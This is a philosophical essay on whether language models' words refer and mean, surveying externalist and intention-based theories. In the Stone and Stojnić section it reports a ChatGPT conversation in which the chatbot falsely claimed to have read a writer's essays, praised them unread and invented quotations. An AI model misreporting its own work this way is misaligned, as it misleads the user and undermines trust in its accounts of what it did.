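Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), written before ChatGPT existed, discusses an imaginary program called SmartCredit. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage, the program gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, which doesn't help. Cappelen and Dever think this is the wrong place to look. Nobody could discover why a banknote is valuable by examining its threads, because its value depends on how people use it. Similarly, they say, what a program's output means depends on its history and surroundings.

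Cappelen and Dever take this approach from Kripke, Putnam and Burge, but they think that existing externalist theories have "crippling anthropocentric biases". In Kripke's account, people name things and intend to pass the names on unchanged. SmartCredit has never done either. Cappelen and Dever don't conclude that its output is meaningless, because philosophers based their theories on human beings, and we could presumably communicate with aliens very different from us. They think we should look for a more general pattern that includes human reference as one example. But they warn against making it too general, since a theory that says only that meaning depends on some relation to the environment would tell us almost nothing.

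For a term like "high risk", they suggest that training does what naming does in Kripke's account. Programmers give SmartCredit many past cases that people have labelled as high or low risk, and adjust it until its answers tend to match the labels. This connects its output to the property of being high risk. But a programmer might label three reliable borrowers as high risk by mistake. The examples would then fit "high risk" imperfectly, and fit "high risk, or one of those three people" perfectly. It is not obvious from the labels which of these the program's output means.

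For names, they use an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. On his view, a speaker keeps something like a file of information for each name, and the name refers to the dominant source of that information, even if much of it is false. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger arrives, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first, they still use "Turnip" to refer to the man who left. But as they learn more about the stranger, he becomes the dominant source of their information, and eventually the name refers to him.

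Cappelen and Dever propose that an AI system can likewise refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. If the information about an applicant comes mainly from Lucie, then SmartCredit's verdict is about Lucie, even if some of the information is wrong.

This principle may give a different result from Mandelkern and Linzen's argument in Luke's case. Suppose the article's author had read about Gödel's proof and attached the wrong name to it. Luke's only substantial information would then come from Gödel, so his "Peano" might refer to Gödel, depending on whether the name itself counts as part of the information. A model trained on a lot of ordinary text about Peano would avoid this problem, since most of its information would come from Peano.

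The principle also depends on what makes a source dominant. Evans thought that some pieces of information matter more than others, so one can't simply count them. Cappelen and Dever add that dominance probably depends on what interpreters care about. They adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that we should interpret people so as to maximise what they know. In Williamson's example, Alex thinks he can read character from faces. He looks at a woman, Bea, and forms three false beliefs about her character, which by coincidence are all true of a woman in New Zealand. Alex's "she" obviously refers to Bea, although more of his beliefs would be true if it referred to the other woman. Williamson's explanation is that Alex can see Bea, so he at least knows that she is in front of him. Cappelen and Dever say that with AI systems we should maximise what we, the interpreters, come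 to know.

If a program receives data about the American economy but comes to rely mostly on the Californian part, whether its forecasts are about America or California may depend on what its users want to know. A similar question could arise about a medical program that continues to adjust itself after doctors have trained it to detect cancer. If its results later differ from the doctors' diagnoses, it may now detect cancer better than they do, or it may have shifted to detecting a more useful medical category or something of no interest. Cappelen and Dever think many such questions may have no answer until people settle on ways of interpreting these systems.

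This makes their view weaker than it first appears. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that Luke's message means something whether or not anybody interprets it. If our interests help determine what a program refers to, its output may not have meaning independently of interpretation in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think we should interpret a model's output in whatever way is most likely to increase our knowledge, but they regard this as a useful pretence because they think the output has no meaning of its own. They say they aren't sure what motivates Cappelen and Dever's stronger claim that it does. Causal history is the obvious answer, but it explains less if interpreters decide which source counts as dominant.

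### One name, many bearers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the principle directly. A system can keep a file on someone only if it can store information about that person, and they argue that a language model stores only information about tokens. Cappelen and Dever might respond that it is enough for the source to have caused the relevant words in the training text, even if the model stores nothing about the source.

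Against this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of the name "Muhammad". Millions of people have this name, but a language model represents it with only one vector, or list of numbers. If the name has many sources in the training text and none is dominant, it refers to nobody. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the name refers to him whenever the model prints it, even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

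The case shows that a name's overall history can't determine whom it refers to on each occasion. The same is true when people use names. A teacher with three pupils called Muhammad doesn't refer to whichever one she has mentioned most often. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, her intention determines which one she means, and a model has no such intention.

A network starts with the same vector for a token wherever it occurs, but its later layers change the vector in response to the surrounding text, so the claim that a model has only one vector for each name is misleading. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", in which "kiwi" could mean a fruit or a bird. They cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which Coenen and colleagues found that the vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different meanings. If a model gives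 a high probability to other birds in place of "kiwi", this also suggests that the word means the bird. Readers can also look at what else the model wrote. People often work out what a speaker means in the same way, although they usually take the speaker's other words as evidence of the speaker's intention.

Names are harder, because most people called Muhammad appear in very little text, and a model may not have a separate cluster for each of them. But the man who wants to know his credit score has presumably entered his name on a form. The model prints "Muhammad" because he entered that name, and it would have printed "Fatima" if he had entered "Fatima". So this use of the name can be traced to him, whatever the name's history in the training text. Cappelen and Dever's principle covers only information from training, so they would need to extend it. The extension seems natural, since Lucie's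 information also reaches SmartCredit when she applies for her mortgage.

A model might also write "Muhammad arrived early" with no context. Then Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that nothing determines which Muhammad the sentence is about. But if a person wrote it as the first line of a story, it wouldn't be about any particular Muhammad either.

Their deeper worry is that effects don't generally represent their causes. Mud on someone's boots may come from a particular field, but it doesn't refer to the field. Likewise, a vector doesn't represent its dominant causal source just by having one. They are right, but the defender of word histories can respond that words in training text, unlike mud, already represent things, so the causal history only has to carry that representation over to the model's output. This leaves open whether it can do so without anyone intending it to.

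### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history alone doesn't determine what it refers to, even for people. He calls the view that it does "naïve externalism". He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism about models depends on it.

His argument relies on a theory of explanation. When we ask why something is the case, we usually want to know why it is the case rather than something else, and a good answer must cite a difference between the two. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. Suppose John has paresis, José and Maryan do not, and only John had untreated syphilis. Then the syphilis explains why John has paresis and the others do not, although only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop it.

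A word's history can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to XYZ, the liquid that fills the seas on Twin Earth, because H2O is part of the history of our word and XYZ isn't. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to oxygen. Every molecule of H2O contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people have pointed at water or talked about it, oxygen has been there too. Oxygen is therefore as much a part of the word's history as H2O is.

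Ostertag considers several ways to repair the theory, but each has a problem. Tracing uses of "water" back to H2O doesn't help, because they trace back to oxygen as well, and so would any ceremony in which somebody first named water. Deferring to chemists, who use "water" in the presence of H2O, doesn't help either, because they also use it in the presence of oxygen. Nor can we say that chemists use "water" only when a pure sample of H2O is present, and don't do the same for pure samples of oxygen, because a thirsty chemist will ask for a glass of water without caring whether it is pure.

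One could restrict the proposal to what chemists say in scientific exchanges. Ordinary speakers would then have to defer to only these uses, and Ostertag finds it hard to see how they could do so without the beliefs and abilities that a naïve externalist wants to leave out. Chemists also don't always use the word in the same way in their work. Ostertag quotes the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who notes that a chemist who needs more water for a warm bath will accept an ordinary mixture of isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of the same element), but will mean something more specific if she is doing an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

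Ostertag considers the reply that a good explanation of why "water" refers to H2O need not answer every question of the form "why not that instead?". He says that once everyone knows the word also traces back to oxygen, the fact that it traces back to H2O doesn't explain why it refers to H2O. This seems right, whether or not one accepts his general theory of explanation.

### What human speakers add

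Ostertag's examples are all about human beings, so if his objection succeeds, it shows that history alone doesn't determine what our words refer to either. It is a reason to think that models are worse off than we are only if people have something that solves the problem and models don't. The problem also arises outside chemistry. Peano's nose was present whenever somebody met Peano, but "Peano" doesn't refer to his nose. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because people name a thing as a man or as a liquid, and causal contact alone doesn't determine which.

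The people who first used a word for water could see it, drink it and distinguish it from other things. They applied the word to what was in the river and the jug, but not to air, although air contains plenty of oxygen. Ostertag's proposed repairs are mostly about what is present when chemists speak, but what people apply the word to seems more important. If someone fills a cup from a stream and says "let's call this stuff water", she is naming a kind of liquid. But this explanation relies on her perception, her purposes and some idea of what kind of thing she is naming, and not only on a causal connection to water.

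Later speakers may not need all of this. When Luke uses the word "water", it refers to H2O rather than to oxygen because the people he learned it from already used it that way. This is the kind of difference that Ostertag asks for. A language model's word could refer to H2O for the same reason, since the people who wrote its training text used "water" for one thing and "oxygen" for another. Mandelkern and Linzen sometimes seem to have this in mind, as when they say that the training text has a history of referential use. But they also say that "water" refers to H2O simply because the stuff in its history was H2O, and Ostertag's objection to that claim is a good one.

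Reference must still pass from the earlier users of a word to the later one. Ostertag emphasises Kripke's condition that the later user must intend to use the word with the same reference as they did. If models can have such intentions, or if Cappelen and Deutsch are right that reference doesn't require deference, he sees no reason in principle why models' words could not refer. But he doubts both claims.

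The word "arthritis" raises a further difficulty, because its history includes people who used it for pains in the thigh. A language model's training text will contain many of their complaints. The history of who used the word for which ailment doesn't by itself show that these people were wrong. In Burge's story, the man is wrong because better-informed speakers use the word differently. So anyone who thinks history fixes what the word refers to must also explain why some past uses count for more than others. Cappelen and Dever could say that doctors' uses are dominant because interpreting the word as doctors do gives us more knowledge. That answer is reasonable, but it again relies on interpreters as well as history.

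### Design in place of intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch proposes another way for a model's words to refer. He argues that many of the words language models produce, including names and many words for kinds, refer to the same things as ours. He says that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether reference requires intentions that models might lack, and he argues that it doesn't. Koch assumes that current models have no mental states, at least in the sense that we do. He points out that if his argument works on that assumption, models' prospects of referring can only be better if the assumption is false.

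In a later paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch explains what he thinks the intention is for. When a person first learns a name, she must intend to use it for whatever it already refers to. After that, she only needs to have no conflicting intention. Kripke needed this condition because people are free to do something else with a name, as in his example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. Models aren't free in this way. Their developers built them to use words as people use them in the training text, so Koch thinks their design ensures the continuity that a person's intention normally provides.

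Mitchell Green disagrees with this account, though not with its conclusion. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, he calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. As Koch reports, Green doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as people do, because models learn from statistical patterns and can't see a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch replies that he did not claim that models and people have similar psychologies or abilities. The point of Kripke's theory is that people can refer to things they could not recognise, and someone who could not apologise or give warnings could still use names.

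Green's alternative comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. According to Green, a person who doesn't know Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs, as long as what he says is sensitive to the sentence's grammar. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of these words would not contain words. Green argues that language models are sensitive to grammar, so their words have their usual meanings too. Koch objects that Austin's kind of act also requires an intention to speak the language in question. He borrows the example of a person who knows English grammar and coughs, happening to make a sound exactly like "go", but who hasn't said the word "go".

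Koch's objection to Green seems fair, but his own appeal to design leaves some questions open. One is how a chatbot's design determines which practice it continues. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the chatbot will normally use "Napoleon" for the aardvark for the rest of the conversation, following her practice rather than the one in most of its training text. The context can probably settle which practice it continues, as it did for the credit score. Another question is whether the design matters by itself or because of what the designers intended. If their intentions matter, Koch's account still relies on intentions, though not the model's.

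As Samuel Wheeler (2025) describes the debate, many writers think we can interpret a model's output as true or false only in the way that Daniel Webster interpreted a rock formation called the Old Man of the Mountain as a sculpture by God. Wheeler disagrees with both these writers and Koch. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he argues that a model's uses of names are not connected to human chains of communication, but that its output can still be meaningful, and true or false. He connects this to the intentions behind the model's design and calls the resulting reference "derivative". If he is right, the history of a name in the training text matters less than Koch, Mandelkern, and Linzen suppose.

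Jessica Pepp also thinks that models' words can refer without intentions, as the title of her paper *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) indicates. In the abstract of her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she says that words can get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them, or from the language they belong to, whatever that person believes or intends. She thinks that human language involves both, and that a model's words get their meaning only from the language. She can therefore say that a model's words differ importantly from ours without concluding that the meaning of the model's words is an illusion.

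Pepp's view needs an account of what makes a string of letters belong to English. The ants' trail looks just like an English sentence, and so would the output of a random letter generator that happened to print one. The most obvious difference between these and a language model's sentence is that the model learned from sentences people wrote in English.

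## The view that the text has meaning even if the model means nothing by it

Training on English sentences can't be enough to make a program's output English, because a bad program could train on the same sentences and print rubbish. So anyone who agrees with Pepp that a model's words get their meaning from the language rather than the model still has to say which ways of processing text preserve its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give an answer that doesn't require the model to belong to our speech community, just as a library's books are meaningful even though the library doesn't belong to that community.

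### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology, like the library or the printing press. Such technologies pass on what people have written but don't have ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are only a technology of this kind, and ask whether that view can explain why the text models produce seems meaningful.

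The text in a library has meaning because somebody wrote it. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of her book. If a faulty photocopier copies the page by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare, although the photocopier itself doesn't refer to anyone.

Lederman and Mahowald say that the biographer's own words have basic meaning and the copies have derivative, or borrowed, meaning. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning, so if models are like libraries, any meaning in their output must be borrowed. Most sentences that models print are new, however, and a new sentence has no original to be a copy of. This makes borrowed meaning harder to accept for these sentences than for ones repeated from the training text.

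### What holds a new sentence together

To deal with new sentences, Lederman and Mahowald start with n-gram models, much simpler programs that choose each word based on what followed the preceding words in a collection of text. If such a program looks back a thousand words, it will nearly always find only one place where those words occurred, so it copies what came next. At the other extreme, a unigram model ignores the preceding words and copies a word at random from anywhere in the collection. When it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, because it is a copy of a word that did. Lederman and Mahowald think that if the model happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has its usual meaning but the sentence as a whole means nothing, because its words came together by chance.

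The words lack some "glue" between them. The next program replaces every name in a sentence with a random name from the collection. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever had this thought, but the sentence seems to be false, and therefore meaningful. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, and the program reliably keeps the original sentence's structure.

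They conclude that a new sentence can borrow its meaning if the process that produced it is causally sensitive to the right feature of the source text, so that the feature carries over to the output. A rough test is whether the output would have the feature if the source text had it, and lack the feature if the source text lacked it.

Lederman and Mahowald propose that the feature is intelligibility. An intelligible sentence makes sense but can be false, like "Shakespeare was born in 2023". The feature can't be grammar, because swapping the words in a sentence can preserve its grammar and still produce nonsense like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Modern models nearly always print intelligible text, and if developers trained one on gibberish, it would presumably print gibberish. So on this view, when a model prints "Arthritis often affects the thigh", it produces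 a false sentence about arthritis.

Lederman and Mahowald don't think whether the text has meaning depends on the fact that the network works with pieces of words and was trained only to predict the next piece. A photocopier responds to patterns of ink, but it reliably copies words. A program that chose one letter at a time could also be sensitive to words, if it were good enough at spelling them. A program that looks back only one or two words is a borderline case. It may print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "plays" often follows "wrote", without a direct connection between the plays and Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that such a program's longer sentences are meaningful, but they don't think the matter is clear.

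The comparison with copying is weakest for individual words. The unigram model copies one particular occurrence of "Shakespeare", whereas a language model's parameters reflect every occurrence in its training text. This matters little when nearly everyone who wrote the word meant the same man. But "boot" means a kind of footwear in Canada and can also mean the back of a car in Britain, and a model trains on text from both countries. If it prints "There is something in the boot", only the surrounding sentences can settle whose meaning the word has, as with "kiwi".

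### English and English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of a text such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, because Carson meant something by her words and the machine didn't significantly alter them. But a photograph of the ants' trail has no more meaning than the trail, and a handwritten copy of Carson's book with enough mistakes loses the meaning of the original. They deny that a language model preserves meaning as a good photocopier does.

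Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first objection is a dilemma about the word "intelligible". An early version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper relied on examples, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to them the definition that an expression is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with that language's conventions. The dilemma depends on whether understanding an expression requires the reader's interpretation to match the producer's.

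If a reader can understand a text without matching the writer's interpretation of it, then any string is intelligible, because there are infinitely many possible languages and a reader can understand the string in line with the conventions of one of them. The model's output then has only the meaning that readers give it, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. If understanding does require a match, nobody can understand the model's output, because the model has no interpretation for the reader's to match.

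The first half of the dilemma does not seem to succeed against Lederman and Mahowald. They agree that ant trails mean nothing, even when the trails form an intelligible English sentence like the one about Peano. On their view, intelligible text has meaning only if its words also descend from meaningful words and the process that arranged them is sensitive to whether its source text was intelligible.

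The second half raises a more serious problem. A reader of a photocopied *Silent Spring* matches her interpretation to Carson's, so it doesn't matter that the photocopier has none. When a model prints a new sentence, there is no author's interpretation to match. Someone who thinks that every meaningful sentence needs an author who meant it will say that a model's "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is meaningless, and only seems false because we imagine a person saying it. Lederman and Mahowald rely on our judgment about this case, and I don't see what else they could offer someone who doesn't share it.

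Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection is that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility at all. Suppose a community speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and writes training text with exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. Training on that text would plausibly produce the same weights, and the network would give the same responses to the same prompts. They conclude that a model is sensitive only to patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility.

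They are right about the network, which would be the same in both communities, like the two small networks trained on identical complaints about arthritis.

However, a photocopier would produce the same result. If we photocopied a page of English and an identical page of English*, the copies would have the same marks on them, but each would presumably mean what the author of its original meant. The copies would differ in meaning because their originals do, even though the photocopier can't detect the difference. A defender of borrowed meaning can likewise say that the other community's network prints sentences of English* and ours prints sentences of English, as an externalist should expect.

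The example also changes what the sentences mean but leaves them intelligible, since speakers of English* understand them. A better test would use unintelligible training text with the same statistical patterns. Suppose the wind happened to trace the entire training text in the sand. The network would again be the same. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that its output would have no meaning, because there would be none to borrow. But they would have to admit that the output lacks meaning because of where the text came from, and that nothing in the network has changed.

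They could still defend their claim about sensitivity, because holding the patterns fixed makes the test too demanding. A mercury thermometer is sensitive to temperature because mercury expands when it gets hot. If the temperature changed but the volume of the mercury didn't, the reading would stay the same, but that wouldn't show that thermometers are insensitive to temperature. Similarly, people write the sentences they do partly because of what the words mean. If "wet" and "dry" swapped meanings tomorrow, people would start to write "the rain made me dry", and a model trained on the new text would write this too. Speakers of English* could produce the same text as us only if they had very different things to say and, by an enormous coincidence, said them with the same strings.

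A defender of borrowed meaning can accept the English* test, but she has to say that the network's sensitivity to patterns in the text explains why its new sentences are coherent, while the origin of the text determines what they mean. This distinction matters most for small differences in meaning that may leave no trace in casual conversation, such as whether "arthritis" covers ailments of the thigh. Her view is less clear if half of the training text came from speakers of English and half from speakers of English*. This problem doesn't arise for a photocopy, because it has only one original.

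### A new name for a new thing

Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a different problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give facts about the person without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever used that name for him, so the name can't have borrowed its reference from an earlier use.

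Their other example is a model that draws a picture with keyboard characters and then names its parts. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draw a house with two windows, name each window, and describe the result. It draws a large window on the left and a small one on the right, and prints "Dorrit is the left window and Quill is the right one. Dorrit is larger than Quill." The last sentence seems true, and it would be false if the chatbot had made the right window larger. Yet in the training text "Dorrit" mostly refers to a character in Dickens, and it can't refer there to this window, which didn't exist until the chatbot drew it.

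If the name's meaning is borrowed, it must come from some other human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources, including the people who rated the model's answers and the model's developers. The raters may have connected the model's words to the world, but a base model, which nobody has rated, could probably do the task well enough to give us equally good reason to think its names refer. The developers' intentions may be general enough to cover new names, just as a thermometer can meaningfully display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about because its makers intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. However, one team might build a network to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same network as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald think it would be odd if "Dorrit" referred to the window only in the second case.

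The user is another candidate, since she asked for the names and intends to use them for whatever the chatbot picks. But Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that feeds random strings to the model, one of which happens to be her request. They think the new names would still refer, although nobody had asked for them. The last candidate is the reader, who takes "Dorrit" to refer to the left window. Lederman and Mahowald find this option the most promising and connect it with Cappelen and Dever's emphasis on interpreters. The difficulty is that a reader could interpret a sentence in the sand just as easily.

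These objections depend on judgments about strange cases. I am less sure than their proponents about the random request, for example. The objections also leave out a simpler source of meaning, the rest of the chatbot's sentence. "Left" and "window" can borrow their meanings in the ordinary way, and there is only one left window in the drawing. Kripke allowed that people sometimes introduce a name with a description, so perhaps the words "the left window" fix the reference of "Dorrit". But it is usually a person who introduces a name, and on the library view nobody has introduced this one.

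Lederman and Mahowald think it is easier to explain this by saying that the model intends "Dorrit" to stand for the left window. That would make it more like a librarian than a library, and it raises the question of whether models have beliefs and intentions at all. Some newer chatbots might avoid part of the problem in the game about Robespierre, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. If a chatbot first writes that it will call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the new name can borrow its reference from the old one.

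### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reach a similar conclusion about the text without treating its meaning as second-hand. (Matthew Stone also co-wrote the 2006 paper on externalism and earlier language software.) They set out three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots say is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
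3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of human beings. Cappelen and Dever, in more recent work, reject the third.

Stone and Stojnić defend the first claim with a ChatGPT conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays without opening the links, told her it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she hadn't written. They argue that we have to treat these statements as meaningful to call them false. They add that calling the text meaningful isn't praise.

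This isn't conclusive, because one can complain about false statements in a play. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but that people use it in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. They can still learn from it, just as someone can learn where Crotone is from hearing that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. Mallory could therefore say that the character Guinzburg talked to lied to her, and that she would have been badly misled had she believed it. Stone and Stojnić think such redescriptions are cumbersome, and worry that the reasons for adopting them would also apply to people.

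They imagine a doctor who means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then gives a patient a test at 4pm, she can fairly say she followed the doctor's instructions. He didn't intend to tell her anything, but it would be bizarre to say the text had no meaning.

Stone and Stojnić make the same point about individual words. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the cat family, Felidae, might accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". What he said is false, even though he didn't intend to use the word "rats". According to the models of speech production that Stone and Stojnić rely on, a concept activates several related words in a speaker's mental dictionary, and the speaker says the most active one. That entry determines which word he has used, whatever he intended. Two speakers use the same word if their entries trace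 back to the same coinage. The "racket" used in tennis and the "racket" that keeps you awake are different words, because the first goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the second began in English as an imitation of a noise.

On this account, a language model uses the word "racket" if something in the network serves as its dictionary entry. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when words such as "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the nearby words are "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić think there is strong evidence that models select between such senses when they write. But the studies they cite, including the one by Coenen and colleagues, are about BERT, which fills in missing words and doesn't hold conversations, so the claim about chatbots is partly an extrapolation.

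Once a system has used a word, the conventions of the language determine what the word means. A chatbot needn't follow these conventions by coordinating with other speakers, which may require intentions. Stone and Stojnić compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as a move because the program acts in accordance with the rules. So, unlike Mandelkern and Linzen, they see no need to treat the model as a member of the linguistic community.

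The main difficulty for this view is that many words refer to different things on different occasions. Philosophers usually say that "she" refers to whoever the speaker has in mind. Stone and Stojnić disagree, citing the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though Thatcher would make sense. Stone and Stojnić explain this by a rule of English that when two clauses draw a parallel, a pronoun in the object position takes its reference from the object of the previous clause. If the parallel were merely a clue to what the speaker meant, they argue, people would ignore it here.

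Stone and Stojnić's explanation of this example is attractive but incomplete. They say that "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two structures. In one, Liz pokes Phil because of what he did, and in the other she pokes Stanley, just as Phil tickled him. Each structure determines who "him" refers to, but something has to determine which structure the sentence has. When a person produces the sentence, the process that produced it could do this. Stone and Stojnić would presumably say the same of a chatbot, but they give no evidence that its network settles on one structure when the surrounding text fits both.

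They apply the same approach to new names. Suppose a friend draws a cockerel and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but has mixed up the two words. Stone and Stojnić say that "Ted" is still the name of the cockerel, whatever the friend intended. This supports the suggestion that the words "the left window" could give "Dorrit" its reference without anyone intending it to.

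Their treatment of "Marion Starlight" is less convincing. They imagine a friend who gives the same description as GPT-4 but is thinking of Paul Barras, who helped to overthrow Robespierre, and has misremembered the history. They say that the text is still about Robespierre. But when the friend revealed the answer, the other players would probably complain that the clues were wrong, and the clues would be wrong only if they were about Barras. GPT-4's clues don't fit Robespierre perfectly. It also wrote that Starlight was the author of a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, which sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. We could ask a human player which of the two he had in mind.

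Stone and Stojnić describe meaning as a low bar and accept that very simple systems can clear it. They imagine a mindless program that finds relevant passages in a collection of text and stitches them together with a few rules for paraphrasing. They think that if this program, or a fast-typing demon with a human mind, had held the same conversation with Guinzburg as ChatGPT did, its sentences would have had the same meanings as ChatGPT's.

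Their human examples don't quite show that so little is required. The man who says "rats" doesn't intend to use that word, but he intends to speak English and to say something about cats. The doctor who texts the wrong person intends his message for someone. These cases show that a sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend, but in each the speaker intended to say something. A person who talks in his sleep may be a better example. If he mumbles that the doctor has found arthritis, he seems to have used the word "arthritis", and it is hard to believe that he intended to say anything. But he learned the word while he was awake, and perhaps he had to intend something then.

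## The view that a speaker must intend to follow the community

Kripke's condition on names is that anyone who picks up a name must intend, at the moment of learning it, to refer to whatever the person he heard it from was referring to. Philosophers call this a deferential intention. Because the condition concerns the moment of learning, a man who had this intention when he learned "arthritis" could presumably still use the word with its usual reference while talking in his sleep.

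When Kripke names his pet aardvark "Napoleon", he does not intend to follow the community's use of the name, although his use has a history that leads back to the Emperor. In a footnote he adds that he could teach the aardvark's name to other people, and their uses would also have a historical connection to the Emperor, but not of the required kind. "Santa Claus" may be a real example. A chain of uses leads back to a historical saint, yet Kripke thinks that children who use the name probably don't refer to him, perhaps because people along the way failed to keep the reference fixed.

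So a word's history can lead back to someone without the word referring to him, as in the aardvark's case. The community makes a reference available, and each speaker adopts it by intending to. On this view, deference is an act of the speaker, which a photocopier or a line of ants can't perform.

The speaker need not know much to have this intention. Suppose a man learned "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the Roman orator, but later comes to think he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke says the man still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain and not on his opinion about it. His intention must therefore be closer to a readiness to keep using the name as he received it, and can't be a resolution to use it as Jones does.

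Kripke put the condition forward with an "I think" and denied that he had a complete theory. He describes a teacher who tells a class that George Smith first squared the circle, using the name of his next-door neighbour. Kripke isn't sure that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour, although they presumably mean to use the name as their teacher does. The aardvark example shows only that a speaker's contrary decision can break a chain. Chains might still continue by default when nobody decides anything. Koch relies on this possibility when he substitutes a model's design for the intention, and some philosophers think there are counterexamples to the condition. Anyone who uses the condition against language models needs a further reason to think that the intention is necessary.

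### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has the right intentions. They also argue that language models lack these intentions, so a model's outputs mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention made "bat" mean the animal, although her listeners could not reasonably have understood it that way.

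They allow that deference sometimes determines what a speaker has said. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which sort of bat the speaker means, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The earlier speaker's intention then determines what she has reported, and Sita may not know what that is. They think such cases are rare, because a person who doesn't know whether an animal or a piece of equipment is in the window normally won't flatly say that there is a bat in it.

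Context raises the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", we most naturally take "she" to be Maya, but if we know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses, we take it to be Sita. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, as long as the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that when a model produces such a sentence, there is no fact about what the sentence means unless the model is relying on something in the user's prompt. That exception could cover many cases, because chatbots mostly write in reply to somebody. For example, a user who asks whether her five-year-old is tall has already chosen the comparison with other five-year-olds.

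These examples show that something has to select among the readings that English allows, but it might not be an intention. On Stone and Stojnić's account of speech, Sita said something false because of how she produced the word, which involved the entry for the animal becoming active in her mental dictionary. Her intention and the dictionary entry agree, so the case doesn't show which explanation is right. Even with no author, "A bat is stuck in the window" would not mean that the door is open, so if nothing selects a reading, the sentence may still have two candidate meanings rather than none.

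### Choosing a language

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have an argument that covers unambiguous words. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and, as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, a community could have given them infinitely many different interpretations. Its conventions determine which language it speaks, so anyone who uses a word must somehow pick out one set of conventions. They think this requires a belief about what the word means in the language, an intention to express a particular thought, and a belief about how other people, or the speaker's future self, are likely to interpret the word.

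A speaker can't make a word mean whatever she likes. If Sita tells a group of Canadians in Toronto that there is something in the boot, she can't mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand it that way. In the window example, she did expect people to understand her, but was unlucky. So on this account the community's usage constrains a speaker partly through her expectations about her listeners.

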